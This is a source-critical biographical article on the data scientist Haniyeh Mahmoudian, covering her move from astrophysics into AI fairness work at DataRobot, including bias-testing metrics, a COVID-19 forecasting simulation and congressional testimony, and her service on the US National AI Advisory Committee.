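# Haniyeh Mahmoudian: from astrophysics to AI ethics at DataRobot and the US National AI Advisory Committee

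## Training in astrophysics and the move into commercial data science

Haniyeh Mahmoudian is a data scientist known for her work on fairness and ethics in artificial intelligence. She trained as an astrophysicist, moved into commercial data science, and in April 2021 became the first Global AI Ethicist at DataRobot, which sells software for building machine-learning models. A year later she joined the National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC), which advises the US president on AI policy.

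The outline below draws mainly on two sources. DataRobot (2021) announced Mahmoudian's post in a press release that also sketched her background. The Org's *Haniyeh Mahmoudian*, an undated profile on a website of company organisation charts and career histories, supplies most of the detail on her earlier jobs.

- No dates known: physics degrees at Sharif University of Technology, Tehran
- 2012: doctoral student in astronomy at the University of Bonn
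- No dates known: data scientist at ACI Worldwide, senior data scientist at Oracle, and a job of some kind at Infor
- June 2019 (probable): joins DataRobot
- April 2021: Global AI Ethicist at DataRobot
- April 2022: National AI Advisory Committee
- September 2024: leaves the DataRobot post

### Physics in Tehran, astronomy in Bonn

The only source for Mahmoudian's Sharif degrees is her profile on The Org, which mentions "advanced degrees in Physics" but does not name the degrees or the years. DataRobot's biographical notes omit Sharif, but this is little reason for doubt, since short corporate biographies often give only the highest degree.

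More sources mention the Bonn doctorate. DataRobot's April 2021 announcement and its undated staff biography both list a PhD in astronomy and astrophysics from the university. So do a speaker's note for a 2022 conference run by MIT Technology Review and Sama's *DataRobot's Global AI Ethicist Haniyeh Mahmoudian, Ph.D* (2023), the written notes to a podcast episode. These sources are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because the conference note describes her research in nearly the same words as the staff biography, and both probably come from one text that she or the company supplied.

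The 2012 annual report of the Argelander Institute for Astronomy, Bonn's astronomy department, is better evidence. It lists an "H. Mahmoudian" among 64 doctoral students. The initial leaves a little room for error, but the surname, field and university all fit. The entry is evidence that she was enrolled but does not show that she graduated, and none of the biographies gives the year of her degree. The subject of her thesis could not be established.

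According to the 2012 report, the university formed the institute in 2006 by merging three older ones, and by 2012 it housed thirteen research groups. Some worked on the evolution of single and double stars, or on how star clusters change as their stars attract one another. Others studied galaxy clusters, dark matter and weak gravitational lensing, the slight distortion of distant galaxies' images by the mass in front of them. In June 2012 the institute gave up its old observatory at Hoher List, in the Eifel hills, and moved away from optical observing. It also ran a data centre for OmegaCAM, a wide-field telescope camera, and the German support office for ALMA, a large array of radio dishes in Chile.

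Research of this kind often involves fitting statistical models to large catalogues or running simulations, and both skills carry over to commercial data science. It is unclear which of these skills Mahmoudian used at Bonn, because the report does not list its doctoral students by group.

### The jobs before DataRobot

The account of her move from Bonn into industry again relies on The Org. According to her profile there, she was a data scientist at ACI Worldwide, which sells payment software to banks and merchants, and a senior data scientist at Oracle, the database and business-software company. Infor, another maker of business software, appears only as a logo in a row of previous employers, with no job title. DataRobot's staff biography refers to her work applying machine learning in "a variety of industries" without naming them.

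The order of these jobs is uncertain too. The profile seems to list the most recent jobs first, which would put ACI Worldwide before Oracle and both before DataRobot. But it gives no dates for either, and someone wrote or updated it after September 2024, so it could also include a job she took after DataRobot.

This uncertainty matters most for Oracle, where, according to The Org, she concentrated on fairness in machine learning, meaning whether a model treats different groups of people alike. The sources do not establish whether she had this specialism before she joined DataRobot. If the Oracle job came first, she arrived with the specialism she later became known for. If it came afterwards, or if the profile describes an ordinary data science job in the light of her later reputation, she may have begun to specialise at DataRobot.

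In a 2021 interview with the technology news site VentureBeat, *How to approach AI more responsibly, according to a top AI ethicist*, Mahmoudian said that "it's all about learning new things". As a new data scientist, she had enjoyed discovering new uses for the technology, but she had also learned that some areas called for caution. She described starting a "journey toward responsible AI", the industry's name for practices meant to make AI systems fair, reliable, explainable and accountable, but did not say when it began or where she was working. The interview does not cover why she left astronomy. She discussed her career path again in March 2023 on *How AI Happens*, a podcast from the data company Sama. The episode notes list her professional journey and a gap she noticed in DataRobot's product among the topics.

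### Joining DataRobot

DataRobot's main product is automated machine learning software, which builds, compares and deploys predictive models with little hand-coding. A bank that wants to predict which borrowers will default would normally have data scientists prepare its records, choose a type of model, tune it, test it and connect it to the bank's systems. With automated machine learning, the bank supplies a table of past loans and marks the column it wants to predict. The software then fits many candidate models to part of the data, scores them on loans it has held back, and ranks them. The bank picks one to use on new applications, and the software continues to track its performance.

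In its April 2021 announcement, DataRobot counted a third of the Fortune 50 among its customers, including major banks and US health insurers, as well as defence, intelligence and civilian agencies of the federal government. VentureBeat reported the company's figure of 2.5 million models built each day. Software that tries many candidate models for each problem discards most of them, so the number that went on to affect anyone must be far smaller.

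Mahmoudian held at least one post at DataRobot, and probably two, before becoming its ethicist. The Org lists her as a customer-facing data scientist, a job that at such companies usually means helping clients apply the software to their own data, and as a data science researcher. Only the research post appears in another source. DataRobot's announcement gives it as her previous position and describes its focus as privacy, bias, trust and ethics in AI, so she was already working on ethics before she had the title. The customer-facing job presumably came first, judging by the order in which The Org lists the two.

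The sources give different dates for when she became Global AI Ethicist. The Org lists her under that title from June 2019 to September 2024, but DataRobot announced the appointment on April 21, 2021, and called the role a new one. DataRobot's date is much more reliable, because the announcement was made at the time and an employer is well placed to know when it created a job. The Org profile probably lists her whole stay at DataRobot under her last title, a common shortcut in online career histories. If so, she joined the company in June 2019, about 22 months before the appointment.

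No second source confirms the June 2019 date or the September 2024 departure. The profile is also imprecise about her NAIAC role. It lists her as an "Advisor", while DataRobot's staff biography and Sama's notes both describe her as a member. Neither slip suggests that anything was made up, but they do suggest that the profile is more reliable on where she worked than on her exact dates and titles.

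The company's accounts are reliable on dates and job titles but much less so on how important her work was, since DataRobot had an interest in presenting itself as a careful maker of AI. When DataRobot (2021) announced in July that she had won a VentureBeat award for responsibility and ethics, it called her role in the product's fairness testing "pivotal". VentureBeat's interview was part of the same award series, and Ted Kwartler, DataRobot's vice-president of trusted AI, was one of the people who had nominated her, so the praise there also came partly from the company.

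### Algorithmic bias

At DataRobot she worked on algorithmic bias, a systematic difference in how a model treats or serves groups of people. It can arise without anyone intending it. If a firm's managers passed over qualified women, a model trained on their decisions will tend to do the same. Deleting the column that records sex may not help, because other columns, such as one showing gaps in employment, can stand in for it. A model can also be less accurate for a group with few examples in the data.

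Deciding whether a model is biased is hard because there are several ways to measure bias, and they can conflict. Mahmoudian told VentureBeat that in hiring, a company would probably want a diverse workforce and so would look for equal representation. In health care, she said, representation would matter less than making sure that the model does not wrongly deny patients access.

Each case corresponds roughly to a standard measure. For hiring it is statistical parity, which means that groups receive the favourable outcome at equal rates, even if the numbers differ. If 200 men and 50 women apply and the model shortlists a tenth of each group, parity holds, although the shortlist has 20 men and 5 women. For health care it is the false negative rate, which is the share the model turns down of the people who should receive a favourable outcome.

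An invented example shows how the two differ. Suppose a hospital uses a model to assign places in a care programme, and 40 out of 100 patients in group A need a place, compared with 20 out of 100 in group B.

| | Places for group A | Places for group B | Statistical parity | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1: a place for everyone in need, and nobody else | 40 | 20 | Fails (40% against 20%) | 0% in both groups |
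| Model 2: the same number of places for each group | 30 | 30 | Holds (30% each) | At least 25% in group A; can be 0% in group B |

The second model satisfies statistical parity, but it leaves at least ten people in group A without care they need and gives at least ten places in group B to people who don't need them. Most people would prefer the first model in a hospital. The choice is less obvious in hiring, because the record of who "deserved" a job may come from biased managers, and a low false negative rate measured against that record would prove little. Someone has to choose the measure that suits each case, because it can't be determined from the data alone.

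Automated machine learning makes the difficulty more pressing because it lets people build models without doing the technical work by hand. Some of them will never have heard of statistical parity or a false negative rate, and they may not know to look for bias unless the software checks for it and explains the result in plain language.

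## Building fairness tests at DataRobot and checking a COVID-19 simulation

Mahmoudian helped build the bias checks in DataRobot's software. According to VentureBeat's award profile, she wrote the platform's code for statistical parity and its natural language explanations, which describe a model's bias in ordinary words. According to the same profile, she also worked on a COVID-19 simulation for the US government. The evidence is much better for the software, because DataRobot has published detailed documentation of its fairness tests.

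The documentation does not name the programmers, so the evidence that she wrote the code comes from her and her employer. VentureBeat's interviewer told her that she had written it, and she discussed the explanations without correcting the claim. In its staff biography, DataRobot says she "initiated" adding the bias and fairness feature, which could mean either proposing it or programming it. These accounts are consistent and there is no particular reason to doubt them, but a feature of this size usually has several authors.

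Mahmoudian may have started working on AI bias before she joined DataRobot. In Mahmoudian (2023), her written testimony for a July 2023 hearing of the US House of Representatives, she said AI bias and responsible AI had been her focus for the past five years. That would mean she started in mid-2018, about a year before she probably joined DataRobot. This makes it somewhat more likely that her fairness work at Oracle came first, although "five years" may be a round number.

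### Testing for statistical parity

For two groups, A and B, the formula for statistical parity, meaning equal rates of favourable outcomes, is:

P(favourable outcome | A) = P(favourable outcome | B)

Each group's rate is the share of its people who get the favourable outcome. The two rates almost never match exactly, so testers look at how far apart they are.

Suppose a hiring model chooses 60 of 100 applicants from group A and 30 of 100 from group B. The selection rates differ by 30 percentage points. Their ratio is 30/60, or 0.5, so applicants from group B are half as likely to be chosen.

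DataRobot's software uses the ratio, which the company's *Bias and Fairness reference*, an undated guide to terms and formulas, calls "proportional parity". The software divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate and compares the result with a threshold, which is 0.8 unless the user changes it. The model in the example would fail, but it would pass if it chose at least 48 people from group B.

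The 0.8 figure matches the "four-fifths" rule in US guidelines on employee selection. Under those guidelines, the ratio was a rule of thumb for spotting possible discrimination, and an employer could have a lawful reason for falling below it. The reference therefore overstates the rule when it describes a lower ratio as a violation of the law.

Before running the test, the user marks up to ten columns as protected features, such as sex or race, and then specifies which outcome is favourable, according to DataRobot's user guide, *Bias and Fairness*. The second step is easy to get wrong because a lending model usually predicts whether a borrower will default, so the favourable prediction is "no". If the user enters "yes", the test will treat the group with the most predicted defaults as the best off.

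The software also checks whether each group has enough records to support a conclusion. The reference gives the example of a dataset with 10,000 men and 100 women, where the software would label the women's data insufficient. After the company puts a model into use, the software can recalculate the scores every day and send an alert if one drops below the threshold. This is useful because a model can become unfair as its applicants change from year to year.

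### Explaining the bias to users

A ratio of 0.5 won't mean much to most hiring managers. Mahmoudian told VentureBeat that people without technical training need an explanation in language they understand, but that it "doesn't solve anything either" to tell them "your model is biased". She wanted the software to point them to the part of the data where the problem was.

DataRobot's *Bias and Fairness*, a product page with the same title as the user guide, describes a tool that does something like this. The tool compares the groups column by column to find where their data differ most. In a hiring model, for example, it might show that women's records contain more gaps in employment. The user could then consider whether those gaps are related to job performance, and try a model without that column. Another chart plots bias against accuracy for several models, so the user can see how much accuracy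 they would lose by choosing a fairer one.

Plain language also helps earlier, when the user has to choose a fairness measure. The software offers a questionnaire in which each answer determines the next question, then recommends a measure. The user guide warns that the questions can't capture every detail of a case and that the recommended measure may not be right. It suggests changing some answers to see how the recommendation changes.

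VentureBeat did not make clear which of these features it meant by "natural language explanations", but Mahmoudian's answer covered both the cause of the bias and the choice of measure. VentureBeat also said her work had helped companies in banking, insurance, manufacturing and other industries find and remove bias. It named no customers and gave no before-and-after figures, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

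### Why the measure has to fit the use

Mahmoudian's contrast between hiring and health care matters when a user chooses a test. For example, a hypothetical clinic might test only for statistical parity.

Suppose the clinic's model approves care for 50 of 100 patients in each group, and every approved patient needs it. In group A, 50 people need care, and in group B, 80 do. The false negative rate, the share of people in need whom the model rejects, is 0% (0/50) for group A and 37.5% (30/80) for group B.

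DataRobot's software reports the same thing the other way round, as a "true favorable rate", which is the share of people in need whom the model approves. At the default threshold, the clinic's model would pass one test and fail the other:

| Measure | Group A | Group B | Ratio | Result at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate (statistical parity) | 50% | 50% | 1.0 | Pass |
| True favorable rate (100% minus the false negative rate) | 100% | 62.5% | 0.625 | Fail |

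According to the reference, measures of representation suit users who control the outcome or are willing to depart from the pattern in past data. The employer in her example controls the outcome because it can decide to hire more women. Measures of error suit users who don't control the outcome and want the model to be equally accurate for everyone, such as the clinic in her other example, which can't decide who is ill.

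In her hiring example, though, equal rates will not produce a diverse workforce if nearly all the applicants are men. An employer that wants equal numbers would need a different measure, which DataRobot calls "equal parity" and illustrates with European rules on company boards.

A model that approves everybody has a false negative rate of 0% for every group, but it is no use to a clinic with limited places. DataRobot therefore pairs the false negative rate with a measure of how often the model correctly turns down people who should not get the favourable outcome.

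The 0.8 threshold is also rather lenient here. If a model approves 98% of the people in need in one group and 80% in another, the ratio is about 0.82 and the model passes. Yet it wrongly turns down 2% of the people in need in the first group and 20% in the second, a rate ten times as high. A hospital would probably want a stricter threshold.

The choice of measure also affects which method to use to reduce bias once a test has found it. The user guide describes two mitigation methods. One gives some records more weight when the software trains the model, and mainly improves statistical parity. The other changes the model's decision in borderline cases and can also improve the true favorable rate, so it would suit the clinic better. Both usually make the model slightly less accurate.

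DataRobot's July 2021 announcement credited Mahmoudian with a role in mitigating bias as well as testing for it. VentureBeat mentioned only the parity code and the explanations. Her part in the mitigation methods now in the product is uncertain.

### The COVID-19 simulation

VentureBeat reported that the US government had "tapped her research into risk level modeling" to improve its COVID-19 forecasting. It did not define "risk level modeling", which probably means estimating how badly the disease would affect a particular place or group.

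In March 2020, DataRobot announced that its data scientists were predicting new COVID-19 cases in US counties (DataRobot, 2020). The company went on to build a simulation to help the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), according to *What does it take to trust AI?*, an undated Government Transformation article by a DataRobot employee, which calls it the Covid-19 Decision Intelligence Platform. This is very likely the simulation in VentureBeat's profile, although the Government Transformation article does not mention Mahmoudian in connection with it.

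The fullest description of the system is in DataRobot's *Five Ways AI Can Help States Solve Their Hardest Problems (Part 1)* (2021), a piece written to interest state governments in the company's products. The system combined a conventional epidemic model with machine learning. The epidemic model calculated how an infection passes through a population from assumptions such as how many people each patient infects, and machine learning adjusted those assumptions every day to match new data. The system used more than 450 variables, including people's movements and estimates of unreported infections, and made forecasts for individual counties up to six months ahead.

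The company said that its forecasts over six to eight weeks had, on average, 21% lower error than all published competing models. The Government Transformation article reported this as "21% higher accuracy", which is a much bigger claim. For example, cutting a 10% error by 21% brings it to 7.9%, which raises accuracy only from 90% to 92.1%. Neither source names the competing models or gives the data behind the comparison, so outsiders cannot check even the smaller claim.

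Even less information is available on fairness. In its account, DataRobot says the system found high infection rates per person in small counties as well as large ones, but gives no results by race, ethnicity or income. There appears to be no public government report or technical paper on how the team tested the simulation for bias or what it found.

Mahmoudian's team probably needed methods beyond the tests in DataRobot's product. According to the user guide, those tests apply to models that make a yes-or-no prediction, whereas a pandemic forecast predicts numbers of cases over time. Bias mitigation is also unavailable for time-series projects, though the guide may describe a later version of the software.

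Comparing the size of forecasting errors in counties with different populations can miss the effects of unequal testing. Suppose two counties of equal size each have 1,000 infections, but testing is scarcer in the second, so officials record 500 cases in the first and 250 in the second. A model that predicted both recorded figures perfectly would pass a test for equal errors, but a government that used the forecasts to distribute supplies would send too little to the second county. DataRobot's use of unreported infections was a sensible response, but how well it worked depends on how good the estimates were.

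### Moderna and the vaccine trials

VentureBeat also reported that Moderna had used Mahmoudian's research in its vaccine trials, but didn't describe how. In an August 2021 interview, Sally Embrey, DataRobot's vice-president of public health, explained why a vaccine maker would want such forecasts.

In such a trial, some volunteers receive the vaccine and others a placebo, and researchers compare how many in each group fall ill. This takes a long time if few people in the area are catching the disease. Embrey told Healthcare Digital's *DataRobot* that when recruiters waited for a surge before opening a site, the surge had often ended by the time they were ready. DataRobot's models predicted surges eight to twelve weeks ahead, which gave the recruiters time to prepare.

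The forecasts were also meant to help recruit more diverse volunteers. Embrey said most of the early volunteers were white health-care workers, and in July 2020 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves vaccines in the US, expressed concern about the lack of diversity. The company's models helped recruiters find places that had a large minority population and were expected to have a surge.

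This complicates Mahmoudian's contrast between hiring and health care. A vaccine trial is part of health care, but representation matters a great deal in it because researchers want to know how the vaccine works across the whole population. Her broader point, that the right measure depends on the decision someone will make with the model, is more convincing, and two models in the same hospital may need different measures.

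Government Transformation reported that DataRobot had found minorities to be poorly represented in the trial data, and that their share of participants rose from 10% to 44% in later trials. The article does not identify the trials or explain how much of the rise was due to DataRobot. Pressure from the FDA would also have led recruiters to enroll more minorities, so the company can't claim credit for the whole increase.

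There is reasonable evidence that federal agencies used DataRobot's models in some way. The notes to another interview with Embrey, on the podcast Empowered Patient (2021), list HHS, the FDA and the National Institutes of Health among the users and mention recruitment for vaccine trials. But this information again seems to come from the company. None of the eleven COVID-19 contracts on a list published by HHS is with DataRobot, though the list is too short to be strong evidence, and DataRobot could have worked through another agency or contractor.

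The evidence for Moderna's use is weaker. Embrey's interview with Healthcare Digital doesn't mention Moderna or Mahmoudian, and Moderna does not seem to have publicly confirmed the use.

Johnson & Johnson's trial is far better documented. The paper *Data-Driven COVID-19 Vaccine Development for Janssen* reports that a machine-learning model called DELPHI identified hotspots with more than 90% accuracy. It credits the model with shortening the trial by six to eight weeks and cutting enrolment by 15,000 people. It also calls this the first successful use of machine learning to speed up a late-stage vaccine trial, which seems to conflict with DataRobot's account of its own work in 2020. The accounts could both be true if DataRobot's forecasts had little effect on the length of a trial, or if the paper missed unpublished work.

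### The impact statement and Hargan's praise

Mahmoudian's team also wrote an impact statement for the simulation. Such statements usually describe a system's purpose, the data it uses, whom it could harm and what its makers have done about it. This one does not seem to be public.

The main evidence for its importance comes from Eric Hargan, who told VentureBeat or the award's organisers that it "broke new ground in AI public policy". He also called Mahmoudian's work "instrumental in assuring that the simulation was unbiased and fair in its predictions". Hargan was deputy secretary of HHS from 2017 to 2021, according to *Eric D. Hargan*, a biography from AHIP, the US health insurers' trade association. He also sat on the board of Operation Warp Speed, the federal programme to speed up COVID-19 vaccines.

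Hargan was therefore in a good position to know whether his department had used the simulation and who had worked on it. His statement is the best evidence that Mahmoudian had a real part in the project, and that people at the top of HHS noticed it. It is much weaker evidence that the simulation was fair. He did not explain what he meant by "fair", which groups the team had compared or how large the remaining differences were, and a deputy secretary would normally have relied on what specialists told him. Nobody would expect him to list the simulation's faults in an award profile, either.

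His claim about new ground seems exaggerated if he meant the idea of an impact statement. Canada's 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making already required federal bodies to assess the impact of such systems, and the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress that year, would have required similar assessments from large companies. He may have meant that the statement was new for a US pandemic model, which is more plausible. VentureBeat also reported him saying that the statement was being considered as a model for legislation, but named no bill or legislator.

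## The post of Global AI Ethicist, 2021 to 2024

Mahmoudian already had a new job when VentureBeat published Hargan's praise in July 2021. On April 21, DataRobot had announced that she would be its Global AI Ethicist, a newly created post, and would lead a new Applied AI Ethics Team. The team was to give customers practical guidance, produce technical resources, and write governance frameworks, which set out who checks a model, at what stage, and who is responsible if something goes wrong. It was also to support "thought leadership", meaning talks, articles and interviews that build a company's reputation for expertise.

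Ted Kwartler, the vice-president of trusted AI, gave a commercial reason for this work. He said people were still sceptical of AI, mostly because of bias and a lack of transparency. DataRobot sold to banks, health insurers and government agencies, so it needed to address those concerns.

The announcement did not specify the team's size or budget, or whether it could delay a release or turn away a customer. Some of the team's work may have predated the announcement. Five days later, in *Leaked AI regulation*, a ZDNet interview reposted on a blog, Mahmoudian told Nichols (2021) that DataRobot had frameworks for assessing the risk and impact of its own projects.

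### Her place in the company

Her biographies from these years place her in different parts of DataRobot. According to MIT Technology Review's speaker note, written soon after she won the VentureBeat award in July 2021, she worked in the company's Trusted AI Center of Excellence, where she led a team of "Applied AI Ethicists" who supplied technical resources to customers. DataRobot's staff biography, written after she joined the federal committee in April 2022, refers only to the Trusted AI team.

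By March 2023 she worked in the office of the chief technology officer, according to *Haniyeh Mahmoudian, Ph.D*, a University of Portland notice for a conference talk. The notice describes her as giving technical and educational guidance and planning how to build ethics into the product. That July she told Congress that she taught AI ethics and worked with DataRobot's engineers and product staff. Neither the notice nor her account to Congress mentions a team.

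She may have stopped leading a team by then, or the later biographies may be less detailed. If she did move to the new office, she was probably closer to the people who decided what the software would do. None of these sources names the person she reported to.

### Ethics and trust

Mahmoudian told VentureBeat in July 2021 that people tend to link ethics directly to bias and fairness, and that this is too narrow. A model that performs badly can also hurt the people it is used on, and some would call that unethical. She wanted companies to consider ethics at every stage of building a model instead of checking the result at the end.

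Suppose a bank's fraud detector wrongly blocks a tenth of men's card payments and a tenth of women's. It would pass a fairness test because it treats the two groups alike, but many honest customers would be unable to pay. In her view, the bank has an ethical problem as well as a technical one.

She also had a tactical reason for the wider definition. When ethics means only bias, she said, it can look like one group pushing its ideas onto others. Engineers who would resist that might accept an argument about good practice.

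The drawback of a broad definition is that a company can count ordinary quality control as ethics. The bank would fix its fraud detector anyway because blocked payments lose it money, but treating a small group unfairly may cost it very little. The definition is useful only if the company also does the work that doesn't pay for itself.

She advised companies to understand their own process, adopt a framework and choose the considerations relevant to their work. She also discussed the human side on *In AI We Trust?*, a podcast from EqualAI, a non-profit that works on bias in AI. The summary of the undated episode, "Dr. Haniyeh Mahmoudian (DataRobot)", lists company culture, the questions to ask before designing a model, and the need to involve several kinds of stakeholder.

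In 2021 she had treated poor performance as a possible ethical failing, but by 2023 she was treating performance and ethics as separate requirements for trust. On Sama's podcast, released on March 30, she described ethics as "a sub-category" of trust in a system. According to the summary of her Portland talk, given a week earlier, organisations that want public trust must make their AI robust, effective and reliable, and use it ethically. The change is mostly one of labels, since a careful company would run the same checks either way.

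Mahmoudian told Sama that the "guard rails" around a model should include governance and ethics as well as good data science, and that the features a system needs depend on who is using it. A data scientist might want error rates for each group, while a loan officer needs to know why a particular application was refused.

### Regulation and privacy

Mahmoudian's first published comments on regulation as Global AI Ethicist seem to be in a ZDNet interview of April 26, 2021, about a leaked draft of the European Union's AI rules. She welcomed the draft's definition of high-risk uses as those that affect people's lives, because practitioners had been working without a definition. She called its auditing requirement "unexpected but not surprising".

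She told Nichols that some regulation was needed because a biased hiring manager is one person in one company and does limited damage, while an AI system used for hiring can do far more. She did not spell out why, but the obvious reason is that many employers can use the same software, so an applicant it wrongly rejects at one firm may be screened by it again at the next.

She also had reservations, saying that some of the EU's requirements might hold back small businesses and start-ups, and that some people might find the rules too prescriptive. She described the EU as protecting its citizens even at some economic cost, and thought that US regulators had to avoid stifling innovation. She did not say how she would balance protection against innovation, or which requirements she would drop for small firms.

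In July she told VentureBeat that regulation was "definitely important", again because it could clear up grey areas. She said companies were trying to deal with bias but had no common standard, and that with rules on testing and auditing they would know what to do and reduce their own risk. This argument applies mainly to companies that want to comply. For those that don't, the size of the penalties and the chance of getting caught probably matter more than clarity.

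Her call for clearer rules also suited DataRobot, which sold tools for testing and monitoring models and could expect more demand for them if the law required such checks. The company's commercial interest doesn't make her wrong, and many people without such an interest have also asked for clearer rules.

She returned to the subject with Puri in the podcast episode *Educating Society on Responsible Use of AI with Haniyeh Mahmoudian*, which must date from after October 2023 because it covers President Biden's executive order on AI. The episode notes list the EU AI Act's risk framework and the need for flexible legislation. Flexibility conflicts with the clarity she had asked for in 2021, because a rule that changes often is harder to plan around. Her solution in 2021 was an arrangement she praised in the EU draft, a committee that would update the list of high-risk uses as the technology changed.

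She wanted the federal government to act on privacy, telling the electronics magazine EE Times, "I would say we still need the foundation from the federal government." She added that it should take care of the privacy protections due to practically everyone in the country. The quotation comes from her undated profile on Qwoted, a service that connects journalists with experts. The profile doesn't give the original article's title or date. The United States had no general federal privacy law while she was in the post. It had separate laws for matters such as health records, and a growing number of state laws, so a person's rights depended partly on where they lived.

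### Briefings and testimony to Congress

VentureBeat said in 2021 that Mahmoudian had briefed "dozens" of congressional offices on algorithmic bias. The figure appears in one of the interviewer's questions, without names or dates, and may have come from the award nomination. Private briefings, often given to a member's staff, rarely leave a public record. The claim is plausible for a company with federal customers, but outsiders can't tell what she recommended or whether any office acted on it.

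Her appearance before a House Armed Services subcommittee on July 18, 2023, is much better documented. The official transcript, *Man and Machine* (House Armed Services Committee, 2024), lists her under her DataRobot title, though she said she was testifying in her individual capacity. The other witnesses were Alexandr Wang, chief executive of the data company Scale AI, and Klon Kitchen of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank.

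She argued for faster adoption of military AI and for more care in using it. She mostly described support roles, such as predicting when equipment will fail or using wearable sensors to detect soldiers' fatigue before it leads to injury. She mentioned lethal operations only briefly, as an area where legal and ethical guidelines are especially important. In the written version, *Testimony of Haniyeh Mahmoudian, Global AI Ethicist* (Mahmoudian, 2023), she said that developers had often treated ethics as "a secondary concern". She wrote that methods for reducing bias, explaining decisions and protecting privacy already existed, but that few developers used them widely.

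Ro Khanna, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, asked what more the Defense Department should do about its ethical principles for AI. Her answer followed a scheme of people, process and technology that she also used in her Portland talk:

- People: train staff to see what each principle means for the system they are working on.
- Process: write the principles into the department's governance rules, with ways to measure whether a system meets them.
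- Technology: design systems that can explain their decisions.

C4ISRNET's *Sluggish procurement stalling Pentagon progress on AI, experts say* (2023) quoted Mahmoudian on the Pentagon's slow purchasing. She argued that data change over time, so a model that takes years to buy may need retraining when it arrives. When Representative William Keating asked for a remedy, she said that the military was not her area of expertise, but that businesses had the same trouble and that standard procedures would speed up evaluation.

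This is a reasonable way to combine speed with care, since inventing a new test for every product would slow an agency down. But a standard test catches only the problems its designers thought of, and Mahmoudian had argued that the right fairness measure varies with the use. The department would need a standard way of choosing tests more than it would need a single standard test. Faster purchasing would also have helped DataRobot, whose customers included defence agencies.

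When Representative Nick LaLota asked which risks the committee should know about, Mahmoudian named the danger of the United States falling behind in military AI research, a surprising answer from an ethicist. She had only about 30 seconds left, and her opening statement had already covered harm to individuals, so it would be unfair to read much into her answer. When Representative Andy Kim asked about an international agreement or treaty, she agreed that countries should work together but did not suggest any terms.

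### Is "ethics" a buzzword?

In 2021, a VentureBeat interviewer asked Mahmoudian whether AI ethics had become a buzzword and how anyone could make sure that the work was real and not a facade.

Mahmoudian conceded that industry used the term as a buzzword, including in marketing. But she said companies were "genuinely starting to think about it" because it benefited them. Surveys showed that they feared losing customers over biased AI, she said, and a bad headline could damage the brand. She was willing to give them the benefit of the doubt, even if they had started a little late.

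The reply is partly right, because a company that fears for its reputation may still fix its models. But that fear helps only if somebody finds out. A person wrongly refused a loan because of a model usually sees only their own refusal, and can't compare it with thousands of others to find a pattern. DataRobot's customer is also the bank rather than the applicant, and the bank may be content with a model that is profitable and slightly unfair.

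The reply also leaves open what a vendor's own ethicist can do when ethics and sales conflict. It is unclear from public accounts of her job whether she could stop a feature, refuse a contract or publish a finding that embarrassed the company. Kwartler said in DataRobot's July 2021 press release that she had "encouraged and challenged" the company to improve, but he gave no example of a decision she had changed. She may have changed several, since companies seldom publicize such disagreements.

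An ethicist who works for a software vendor has one advantage over an outside critic. If she persuades the company to put a bias test in its software, every customer gets the test, including those who would never have asked for it. That is probably the best argument for the post, and Mahmoudian's work on the fairness tools supports it, though she did most of that work before she had the title.

Her 2023 testimony was less generous to the industry than her 2021 reply. If few developers were using methods that already existed, concern for reputation had not been enough to make them do so, and her case for regulation looks stronger than her case for giving companies the benefit of the doubt.

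### Awards

Mahmoudian won VentureBeat's Women in AI award for responsibility and ethics in July 2021, three months into the job. Kwartler, one of her nominators, ran DataRobot's trusted AI work and may well have been her manager. The company also had a nominee in the Rising Star category, the product manager Catherine Bozhenko. Colleagues often make such nominations, so the prize partly reflects her standing inside the company.

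The other honour, being named an AI ethics leader by Forbes, is harder to assess. It appears in biographies from Sama, the University of Portland and Qwoted. The Portland and Qwoted versions are almost word for word the same, and Sama's is close, so they probably share a source. None includes the title or date of the Forbes article, or an explanation of how Forbes chose the names. Forbes also publishes pieces by outside contributors, which usually carry less weight than the work of its own staff.

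### Leaving DataRobot

The Org dates her departure to September 2024, about three years and five months after the post was announced. It gives no reason, and it is unclear whether DataRobot appointed a successor. There appears to be no reliable public record of a later job.

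## Service on the National AI Advisory Committee

For most of her time as DataRobot's ethicist, Mahmoudian also sat on the National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC). She joined in April 2022 and later co-chaired its AI Futures working group, which looked at AI's longer-term opportunities and risks. Her dates and titles on the committee are more certain than those of her company jobs because they appear in official minutes, reports and member lists. But the committee published almost everything in its own name, so it is seldom possible to tell what she contributed.

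### The committee and its powers

The National AI Initiative Act of 2020, part of the defence act for fiscal year 2021, set up a programme to coordinate federal work on AI. It also required a committee of at least nine members to advise the president and the White House office in charge of the programme. The committee could make recommendations but not write rules or give orders to agencies.

According to its first annual report, NAIAC (2023), the law gave the committee thirteen subjects to cover, including US competitiveness, the workforce, legal accountability and "progress toward artificial general intelligence". Artificial general intelligence usually means AI that can match people at a very wide range of tasks.

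The Department of Commerce received 487 nominations for the committee. It named Mahmoudian and 26 others on April 14, 2022, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce Appoints 27 Members to National AI Advisory Committee*, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which administered the committee. Twelve of the 27 worked for companies, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and Anthropic. Most of the others came from universities and non-profits, and one came from the AFL-CIO, a trade union federation. Members had three-year terms, and the department said they could serve a second term if the secretary agreed.

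Members were unpaid. They had to disclose their finances and, unless they had a waiver or an exception applied, stay out of any matter in which they or their employer had a financial interest. That rule was relevant to Mahmoudian because DataRobot had federal customers and the committee advised on how agencies should buy and manage AI. Members also had to add a disclaimer if they mentioned the committee when giving their own opinions, which is probably why she told Congress in July 2023 that she was testifying in her individual capacity.

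### Her first-year working groups

The committee split into five working groups at its first meeting, on May 4, 2022, and each member was to serve on two, according to the government technology site MeriTalk. Mahmoudian joined the groups on research and development and on the workforce. The groups gathered evidence and drafted material for the full committee to debate.

In the research part of its first report, the committee proposed an AI Research and Innovation Observatory to measure technical progress and track federal spending on AI. It urged the government to carry out an existing plan for a National AI Research Resource, which would give students, non-profits and small firms data and computing power they can't afford. On the workforce, it asked for more detailed and up-to-date labour market data so that workers could see which skills local employers wanted. It also asked for more AI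 expertise among federal employees.

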